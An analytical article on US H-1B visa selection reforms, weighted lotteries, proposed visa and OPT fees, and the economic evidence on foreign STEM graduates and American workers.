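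| Change from a random lottery | Neufeld: median pay | Neufeld: large outsourcing firms | Neufeld: F-1 graduates | Penn Wharton: mean pay | Penn Wharton: F-1 graduates | Penn Wharton: computer services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted lottery | +3% | +10% | −7% | +8.5% | −3% | −6% |
| Lottery weighted by pay, adjusted for regional prices | +12% | −15% | 0% | +9% | −1% | −5% |
| Wage-level ranking | not simulated | not simulated | not simulated | +33% | −8% | −35% |
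| Compensation ranking | +51% | −61% | +7% | +49% | +1.5% | −48% |

Some of the disagreement is only about what each model measures. Neufeld reports the median, but Penn Wharton found that most of the increase in pay came near the top, which raises the mean more than the median. He also counts a handful of companies that register more than 2,000 workers in a year, while Penn Wharton counts an industry that receives half of all H-1Bs and includes many smaller businesses. The biggest firms could therefore gain visas while the industry as a whole loses them.

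The choice of wage level probably matters more. Neufeld used the level the employer certified, which depends on the job's requirements. The final rule uses what Penn Wharton calls the equivalent wage level, the highest level the offered pay reaches. A graduate in a Level I job who earns a Level III wage gets one entry in Neufeld's simulation but three in the real lottery. His method therefore probably made the rule look worse for well-paid graduates than it is, and better for firms that pay close to the minimum.

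It may also help explain why Neufeld's results changed. In January he found that wage-level ranking would cut visas to H-1B-dependent employers, those with a large share of their staff on the visa, by 41%. In September he found that the weighted lottery would give those employers 4% more visas. The January records contained no certified wage levels, so he inferred them from pay, occupation and location. The two rules also differ in that a strict ranking fills Level IV first, while a weighted lottery gives Level II workers better odds than Level I workers.

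In the models, ranking applicants matters more than how officials measure skill. In Penn Wharton's model, a lottery weighted by pay raises mean pay by barely $600 more than the DHS rule does, while either form of ranking adds at least $37,000. Neufeld finds a larger benefit from weighting by pay, partly because his version gives the best-paid quarter of applicants four times as many entries as the lowest-paid quarter. Penn Wharton made the odds proportional to pay, so someone on $200,000 had only twice the chance of someone on $100,000. Neufeld suggested that DHS could go further by giving the four groups 2, 4, 8 and 16 entries.

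### Objections to ranking by pay

Young workers usually earn less than older ones in the same job. Neufeld replies that foreign students tend to enter well-paid fields, and that ranking by pay would remove much of the competition they face from lower-paid computer staff. Both models support him on the total number of graduates, but different graduates would get the visas. In fiscal 2024, the median F-1 graduate who got an H-1B earned $101,000. Under compensation ranking, nobody earning less than $130,000 would have received a visa that year, so a typical graduate's chance would have fallen from modest to zero.

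His remedy is to adjust pay for age. Neufeld compares a 25-year-old offered $140,000 with a 64-year-old offered $150,000. If both retire at 65, the younger worker will contribute far more. He would estimate each applicant's earnings until 65 and discount future years by 3%. In a lottery weighted by pay and adjusted for regional prices, this gives F-1 graduates 12% more visas than a random draw, but it reduces the gain in median pay from 12% to 8%. The Economic Innovation Group, another Washington think tank, similarly proposes selecting people by expected lifetime earnings.

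Many H-1B workers leave long before 65, though, and Neufeld's January study assumed that 10% drop out every year. If a 25-year-old and a 45-year-old earn the same salary and never get a raise, the younger worker's future pay is worth 55% more with no dropouts but only 7% more if 10% leave each year. An age adjustment still makes sense, but the version he proposed to DHS favors younger workers much more than his own assumption about dropouts supports.

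Start-ups often pay partly in shares, which are not included in the wage levels. Neufeld says a compensation ranking could include them, but concedes that it is hard to value shares in a company that has no valuation. He argues that start-ups might do well even if visas were ranked by salary alone, since they would no longer compete with lower-paid IT jobs. He had no data on start-up salaries to test this.

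Regional costs are easier to deal with. A salary buys less in San Francisco than in Ohio, and adjusting for local prices would cost only about $700 million of the $114 billion a year that Neufeld attributes to compensation ranking. But the adjustment would bring back one way to cheat. Neufeld warns that employers can raise a job's wage level by moving the worksite to a cheaper area, and the same move would raise an adjusted salary.

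As with merit green cards, selecting H-1B workers by pay leaves out the benefits they create for other people. Neufeld answers that people who create such benefits also tend to earn more, and that no other single measure is clearly better. His answer is more convincing for the H-1B than for green cards, because universities and other cap-exempt employers could still hire a poorly paid scientist.

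Penn Wharton also found that compensation ranking would lower the share of visas going to STEM workers from 83.6% to 79.3%, mainly because more managers would get in, and the share going to women from 32.5% to 29%. The share going to doctorate holders would more than double, to about 11%. For someone who mainly wants research talent, that increase could make up for the smaller share of STEM workers. Neufeld's studies don't report results for women.

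### What happened in March 2026

The first weighted lottery drew 211,600 registrations, 38.5% fewer than the year before. According to SHRM, an association of human resources professionals, Level I workers made up 17.7% of those selected. Penn Wharton had predicted 14%, compared with 27% under a random draw. The rule moved visas away from Level I workers, but a little less than expected, probably because the pool was smaller. There were about 2.5 registrations per visa instead of four, which improved the odds for Level I workers too. Among clients of Manifest Law, an immigration firm, 24.5% of Level I applicants were selected, compared with the 15.3% DHS had forecast, but one firm's clients may not be typical.

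Neither model predicted how many winners would have advanced degrees from US universities. Their share rose from 57% to 71.5%, while Penn Wharton had expected the new rule to barely change the overall balance between bachelor's and higher degrees. The most likely reason is that many applicants from abroad dropped out after the government imposed a $100,000 fee on petitions for them in September 2025.

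The forecast that outsourcing firms would receive 8% more visas fared worst. Registrations by the largest ones fell by 92%, from 24,946 to 2,055, according to a presidential proclamation described in EconoTimes' *H-1B Registrations Fall at Infosys, TCS and Cognizant* (2026). Infosys's fell from 8,886 to 759 and Tata Consultancy Services' from 5,955 to 284. Neufeld had warned that his simulation assumed employers would keep registering as before, and that the fee might change who applied. But he also thought outsourcing firms might keep registering and avoid the fee by first bringing staff in on L visas, which are for transfers within a company. That didn't happen on any large scale in 2026.

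His explanation of how the rule favors these firms could still be right for those that do apply. The figures don't separate the effect of the fee from that of the new lottery, and in Business Today's *H 1B visa registrations plunge 92% as top six Indian IT firms* (2026), Nasscom, the Indian IT industry's trade body, gave another reason for the drop: the firms were hiring more people locally in the United States. The firms haven't stopped using the visa, either. Bickerton's *H-1B Approvals Surge Eightfold at Major Texas Tech Employer* (2026) reported that Infosys's approvals for new employment rose from 257 to 2,088 in the year to September 2026. Infosys had only 759 registrations, so it can't have won most of those approvals in the March draw.

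USCIS said the fall in registrations showed that the days of abuse were over, the Miami Herald reported. To check that, researchers would need to know what the lottery winners earn, who employs them and how many came from US universities. In October 2025, Neufeld asked DHS to publish those records for the 2026 lottery. By the time the visas ran out in July, USCIS had released only preliminary totals.

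## Foreign graduates, visa fees and American workers

The fee that kept many employers out of the March 2026 lottery grew out of an older dispute over whether skilled visas hurt American workers. Neufeld accepts part of the complaint, and told Congress that some employers use the H-1B to bring in workers with "middling talents and middling pay". He wants to fix how the government picks and prices those workers, but opposes most of the barriers the Trump administration has put up instead.

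### Three views of the problem

Daniel Costa and Ron Hira made the labor case in a 2020 report for the Economic Policy Institute, and they blame the wage rules. Employers had certified 60% of H-1B jobs at the two lowest wage levels, which correspond to about the 17th and 34th percentiles of local pay in the occupation. A company can therefore legally hire a foreign worker for less than the local median, and a worker whose visa depends on the job cannot easily complain. Costa and Hira want higher wage floors and stronger rights for migrant workers. But the wage levels are legal minimums, and many employers pay more. A junior job should also pay less than the median in an occupation with many experienced workers.

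The Center for Immigration Studies shares the complaint about pay but wants fewer foreign workers. Its *More on Trump's $100,000 H-1B Proclamation* argues that employers can pay foreigners less and hire them without first looking for an American. The center would also abolish OPT, which exists only by regulation. A federal appeals court upheld the three-year version in 2022, but the center's *OPT Needs to End* points out that the administration can still end it. A DHS spokesperson quoted in *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026) similarly called OPT a "pipeline for cheap foreign labor".

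If the problem is that foreign workers are too cheap, the most direct remedy is to make employers pay as much for them as they would for an American. IFP published two proposals of this kind in 2026.

### Payroll taxes and wage floors

Most international students don't count as US residents for tax purposes during their first five calendar years in the country, so neither they nor their employers pay Social Security and Medicare taxes on OPT wages. Each side normally pays 7.65%, so on a salary of $100,000, a company saves $7,650 a year by hiring an OPT graduate instead of an American, and the graduate saves the same amount. In January, the Institute for Progress estimated in *The Cost of the OPT FICA Exemption* that ending the exemption could raise tens of billions of dollars.

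Ending the tax break is the easiest of the reforms to defend, because it removes an advantage that has nothing to do with talent. The main objection is that many of these graduates will leave before working the ten years normally needed to qualify for a Social Security pension. But a tax break for employers is an odd way to compensate them.

The second proposal, which IFP set out in March and July, is "experience benchmarking" of prevailing wages. The survey behind the four wage levels records what people in an occupation earn but not how long they have worked. IFP would compare foreign workers' pay with that of Americans who have similar experience.

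Suppose, for illustration, that the 17th percentile of pay for all software developers in a city is $100,000 and the 34th is $120,000. Suppose also that the median is $95,000 for new graduates and $160,000 for developers with fifteen years' experience. Today, an employer can put a developer with fifteen years' experience in a Level II job and pay $120,000. If the wage floor were the median for workers with the same experience, the employer would have to pay that developer $160,000. The floor for a new graduate in a Level I job would fall from $100,000 to $95,000.

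Such a rule would burden outsourcing firms most, because they employ many mid-career staff. Labor advocates would probably prefer the first half of the example to the second. The Labor Department has proposed its own change to prevailing wages but had not issued a final rule by early September 2026.

### The $100,000 fee on workers from abroad

President Trump took a blunter approach in September 2025 with a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B petitions filed over the following year. In it, he said employers had "deliberately exploited" the visa to replace Americans with cheaper workers, HR Dive reported. USCIS later explained that the fee applied to new workers living abroad, according to CBS News' *USCIS clarifies who must pay $100,000 fee for H-1B visas*. Students already in the United States could change status without paying it.

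Cap-exempt employers did have to pay the $100,000 fee. Neufeld pointed this out on X soon after the announcement, naming national laboratories and research universities among those affected, and College Towns' *Impact of $100K H-1B Fee on International Students and US Higher Ed* quotes his posts. He later told Congress that cap-exempt organizations had recruited 14,000 PhDs and 5,000 physicians from abroad between 2017 and 2022, and that the fee would probably have blocked those hires. This is a strong objection, since few hospitals or laboratories can add $100,000 to the cost of a hire. But the fee probably did more than any selection rule to drive away the outsourcing firms Neufeld had criticized for years.

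The courts have mostly ruled against the $100,000 H-1B fee. In June 2026, Judge Leo Sorokin struck down the policy nationwide in a case brought by 20 states. He held that the fee was a tax Congress had never authorized and that the administration had skipped the required rulemaking (IANS, *White House Vows to Appeal Ruling Striking Down $100K H-1B Fee*, 2026). The White House replied that a judge in Washington had upheld a nearly identical order. In July, a federal appeals court refused to reinstate the fee during the appeal (Mehta, *US Appeals Court Rejects Trump Bid To Reinstate $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee*). In late September, a California judge threw out the policies implementing the fee, also on rulemaking grounds (Law360, *Calif. Judge Vacates Trump's $100K H-1B Fee Policies*).

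### The proposed fee on every capped H-1B

In August 2026, DHS tried again through formal rulemaking, proposing a $103,265 fee on all 85,000 capped petitions, on top of the roughly $3,595 a typical employer pays now. This version spares cap-exempt employers but covers foreign students. DHS wants to raise $8.8 billion a year for the immigration system, with 64% going to agencies other than USCIS.

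The revenue depends on employers still wanting all 85,000 visas. In its September Q&A, IFP compared five estimates of how employers would respond. Three use a simulation by George Borjas, which starts from the difference in pay between H-1B workers and similar Americans. The more an employer saves on wages, the more it will pay for a visa.

| Estimate | Basis | Fall in demand | Fall in capped H-1Bs |
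|---|---|---|---|
| Borjas | H-1B workers earn 16% less | 63% | None |
| Ozimek and He | Same simulation, but they earn 5% less | About 70% | 13% |
| Clemens | Same simulation, but they earn 6% more | 78% | 38% |
| 2025 fee | Petitions for workers abroad | 91% | 75% |
| IFP survey | Employers' own predictions | 77.5% | 36% |

IFP estimated that demand would have to fall by 65% before any visas went unused. It started with the 343,981 registrations for fiscal 2026 and assumed that 71% would lead to an approved petition, which gives about 243,000 serious applicants. Applying the same method to the 211,600 registrations of March 2026 gives a threshold of 43%, though the first fee had already reduced that number of registrations.

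Three of the five estimates share one model, so they are not fully independent. The 91% fall reflects what employers actually did, but they could avoid that fee by hiring a student, and some may have waited for the courts to strike it down. DHS calls the drop a short-term shock. IFP answers that the drop grew from 81% in the first full month to more than 97% in the last. That is hard to reconcile with a short-term shock, but it doesn't rule out that employers were hiring students instead or waiting for the courts. Companies answering a survey about a fee they oppose also have a reason to exaggerate. A drop of 13% to 38% seems more plausible than one of 75%.

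This matters for IFP's claim that the government would probably lose money. IFP estimates that new H-1B workers would pay $133 billion in federal taxes over ten years. If the number of visas fell by 75%, taxes and fees together would come to $74 billion, even with better-paid workers. But by the same method, the government would gain almost $60 billion if visas fell by 13%, and slightly if they fell by 38%. These figures leave out any loss of innovation, which is the better argument against the fee.

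The fee is also an awkward response to alleged underpayment. If H-1B workers really are underpaid, a higher wage floor would give the money to them. In *DHS Proposes Another Six-Figure H-1B Fee*, David Bier of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, complained that DHS plans to make money off the alleged underpayment.

IFP's legal objection looks strong. The law allows USCIS to charge for "adjudication and naturalization services", but the proposal would spend nearly $3 billion on immigration courts and about $1 billion on Immigration and Customs Enforcement. DHS itself wrote that it wasn't tying the fee to a specific service. Still, IFP says a higher fee could help direct visas to top talent. It suggests starting at $103,265 and lowering the price until enough employers commit to fill the cap, though it thinks Congress would have to authorize that too. This auction would work much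 like Neufeld's ranking by pay, but it would use what employers will pay the government instead of what they pay the worker.

### The proposed fee on OPT

The third fee would be due before foreign graduates apply for H-1B visas. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), published on October 8, would charge universities $70,000 for a student's first OPT and $30,000 for any later one, including the STEM extension. Comments were due in early November.

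Per year of work, this is much more expensive than the H-1B fee. That fee, $103,265, comes to about $17,000 a year over the six years an H-1B can last. A STEM graduate who used all three years of OPT would cost about $33,000 a year, and a graduate in another field would cost $70,000 for one year. If both rules took effect, keeping a STEM graduate through OPT and into a capped H-1B would cost more than $200,000.

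DHS says the fee would reduce fraud and make schools choose more carefully. It cites more than 10,000 OPT participants at "highly suspect" employers, some with hundreds of students registered at residential addresses. In IFP's *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026), Neufeld and five co-authors note that these cases are about 3% of participants and argue that DHS could bar suspect employers instead. They also correct DHS's claim that only about 20% of foreign students use OPT. That figure counts everyone enrolled, including first-year students who can't use post-graduation OPT yet. Among graduates, the share is 54%.

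The forecasts of harm are much less certain than these corrections. IFP cites an economics paper, apparently Clemens (2026), in *Taxes on High-Skill Immigration*, for a forecast that OPT participation would fall by 23% to 99%. In IFP's own survey, students were 40–80% less likely to try to stay. Neufeld and colleagues put the eventual cost at $362 billion a year in GDP, almost exactly the midpoint of an estimated range he had helped produce a year earlier.

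### The estimate in *Brain Freeze*

*Brain Freeze* (Clemens, Neufeld and Nice, 2026), first released in September 2025, examines what would happen to the STEM workforce and the economy if far fewer foreign graduates entered that workforce. It combines government records on foreign students, obtained through a freedom of information request, with census data and surveys of college graduates. The records show that 78% of foreign STEM graduates start work in the United States right after their degree. Eight years after graduation, about 38% are still in the country.

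Their main scenario cuts the number of foreign STEM graduates entering the workforce by a third. One of their two ways of reaching that figure assumes that several new restrictions together keep students away: the end of OPT, H-1B selection by seniority, and the end of "duration of status", which let students stay for as long as their studies took. In a survey of 611 prospective students, the reported likelihood of enrolling fell from 67% to 57% without duration of status and to 48% without OPT. (The paper gives these drops as 16 and 29 percentage points, but they are 10 and 19.) The survey went out through recruitment platforms, and people often don't do what they say they will in surveys.

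The other method assumes that OPT disappears but just as many students come. About 48 of every 100 foreign STEM graduates now move on to a longer-term work visa, 34 of them after OPT and 14 directly. Clemens and colleagues assume that half of the 34 would find a sponsor without OPT. That leaves 31 of every 100, a fall of 35%. The result depends heavily on this assumption, for which they offer no direct evidence.

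The step from graduates to GDP is short enough to follow in full. Foreign-born workers with US degrees make up 18.7% of the high-skill STEM workforce, so losing a third of them shrinks it by 6.2%. That workforce is 4.7% of the labor force, which makes the loss 0.29 percentage points of all workers. From a study of American cities by Giovanni Peri, Kevin Shih and Chad Sparber, they take the estimate that each percentage point adds 0.27 to 0.54 points to annual productivity growth:

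0.29 × (0.27 to 0.54) ≈ 0.08 to 0.16 points a year

After ten years, GDP is 0.8% to 1.6% smaller, or $240–481 billion a year in an economy of $30.4 trillion.

However, the calculation wrongly applies the full loss of a third of all US-trained foreign STEM workers in each of the ten years. The policies would mainly reduce new cohorts, so most of the existing workforce would stay and the loss would build up gradually. If the shortfall grew evenly over the decade, the loss in the tenth year would be about half as large, or $120–240 billion. The shortfall would grow even more slowly than that, because replacing a whole workforce takes longer than a decade. The $362 billion estimate for the OPT fee probably has the same problem, since it combines a nearly identical fall in the workforce with a nearly identical fall in GDP. The method also understates the loss in one respect, because it counts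 only lost productivity growth and leaves out what the missing workers would have produced themselves.

A further difficulty is that the H-1B cap is oversubscribed, so when a foreign graduate leaves, someone else can take the visa. Clemens and colleagues respond by pointing to what happened after 2008, when the government lengthened OPT for STEM graduates. The number using it rose sixfold by 2019, but H-1B arrivals from abroad didn't show a lasting fall. That suggests the two groups weren't competing closely for capped visas, perhaps because many graduates went to cap-exempt employers. Clemens and colleagues call this evidence indirect. It also comes from an expansion of OPT, and a sudden cut might have different effects.

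Some of what they feared has since happened. Neufeld told Congress that new international enrollment fell by 17% in fall 2025. The weighted lottery began the following March, and DHS published a rule ending duration of status in July 2026, according to Brookings' *What does the new duration of status rule mean*. But the enrollment drop came before either rule, so it can't be evidence of their effects.

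### Do skilled migrants displace Americans?

The best evidence of displacement comes from the H-1B lottery. Kirk Doran, Alexander Gelber and Adam Isen used tax and patent records to compare companies that won visas in the fiscal 2006 and 2007 lotteries with companies that entered and lost. Because the winners were random, other differences between the companies should average out. An extra visa raised a company's total employment moderately at most, so the new worker largely took the place of someone else. The economists found no significant increase in patents, and some evidence of lower average pay and higher profits.

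Their study can't show whether the "someone else" was an American or another immigrant whom the company would have hired instead. It also doesn't follow people who found work at a different company, and those early lotteries covered only applications that arrived on the last day before the cap filled. A study by Parag Mahajan and colleagues is more informative about displacement inside companies, because it used the much larger lottery of 2007 and census records that identify native-born workers. Companies that won the lottery grew and were more likely to survive, and they had no net loss of jobs for college-educated natives.

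Workers in an occupation may still lose as a group. John Bound, Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales built a model of the market for computer scientists during the technology boom of 1994 to 2001 and simulated it without the growth in foreign hiring. In the simulation, wages for US computer scientists in 2001 were 2.6–5.1% higher, and 6.1–10.8% more Americans worked in the field. But the economy produced less, and consumers paid higher prices. Many of the Americans who would have joined the field had jobs in other occupations instead. The size of these effects depends on the model's assumptions, but the pattern supports Costa and Hira on the point that a policy can help the country and still lower American programmers' pay.

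Peri, Shih and Sparber compared 219 cities from 1990 to 2010. City-level data can capture benefits that spread beyond the employer. To separate the effect of immigration from that of local booms, they predicted each city's inflow from where foreign STEM workers had lived in 1980 and from national changes in H-1B policy. Cities with larger predicted inflows had faster wage growth for native-born workers, especially college graduates. They concluded that foreign STEM workers could explain 30–50% of US productivity growth over those twenty years.

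That is a remarkable share for a group that makes up only about 1.4% of the labor force even now. Inventors have effects out of proportion to their numbers, but cities that attracted foreign engineers in 1980 may also have been better placed to benefit from the computer boom, even without more immigrants. The direction of the estimated effect is therefore more believable than its size, which *Brain Freeze* relies on.

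Britta Glennon studied how multinationals responded when the H-1B cap fell in 2004, comparing companies that relied more on the visas with those that relied less, before and after the change. The more dependent companies expanded abroad, particularly in Canada, India and China. The most international companies hired nearly one person overseas for each visa they lost. Her study doesn't measure American employment directly, and smaller businesses have no foreign offices to expand, but her findings weaken the assumption that every blocked visa becomes a job for an American.

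The evidence from 2026 is mostly about pay. Borjas's estimate that H-1B workers earn 16% less than similar Americans is the administration's best support for the underpayment claim. Jiaxin He and Adam Ozimek put the gap at 5% after correcting what they identified as errors, and Michael Clemens found a 6% premium. Clemens is Neufeld's co-author and, like IFP, has received support from Coefficient Giving, so his corrections deserve the same scrutiny as Borjas's estimate. Even if H-1B workers earn more on average, outsourcing firms could still be underpaying them while technology companies pay extra, and a fairly paid immigrant can still compete with an American for a job.

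Doran and colleagues' finding helps Neufeld in one way, though restrictionists have more reason to cite it. They found that extra H-1B visas awarded by lottery led to little innovation, which is roughly what one would expect if, as Neufeld says, the lottery gives many visas to workers with ordinary skills. No one has tested whether giving visas to the best-paid applicants would lead to more, because the United States has never awarded H-1Bs that way.
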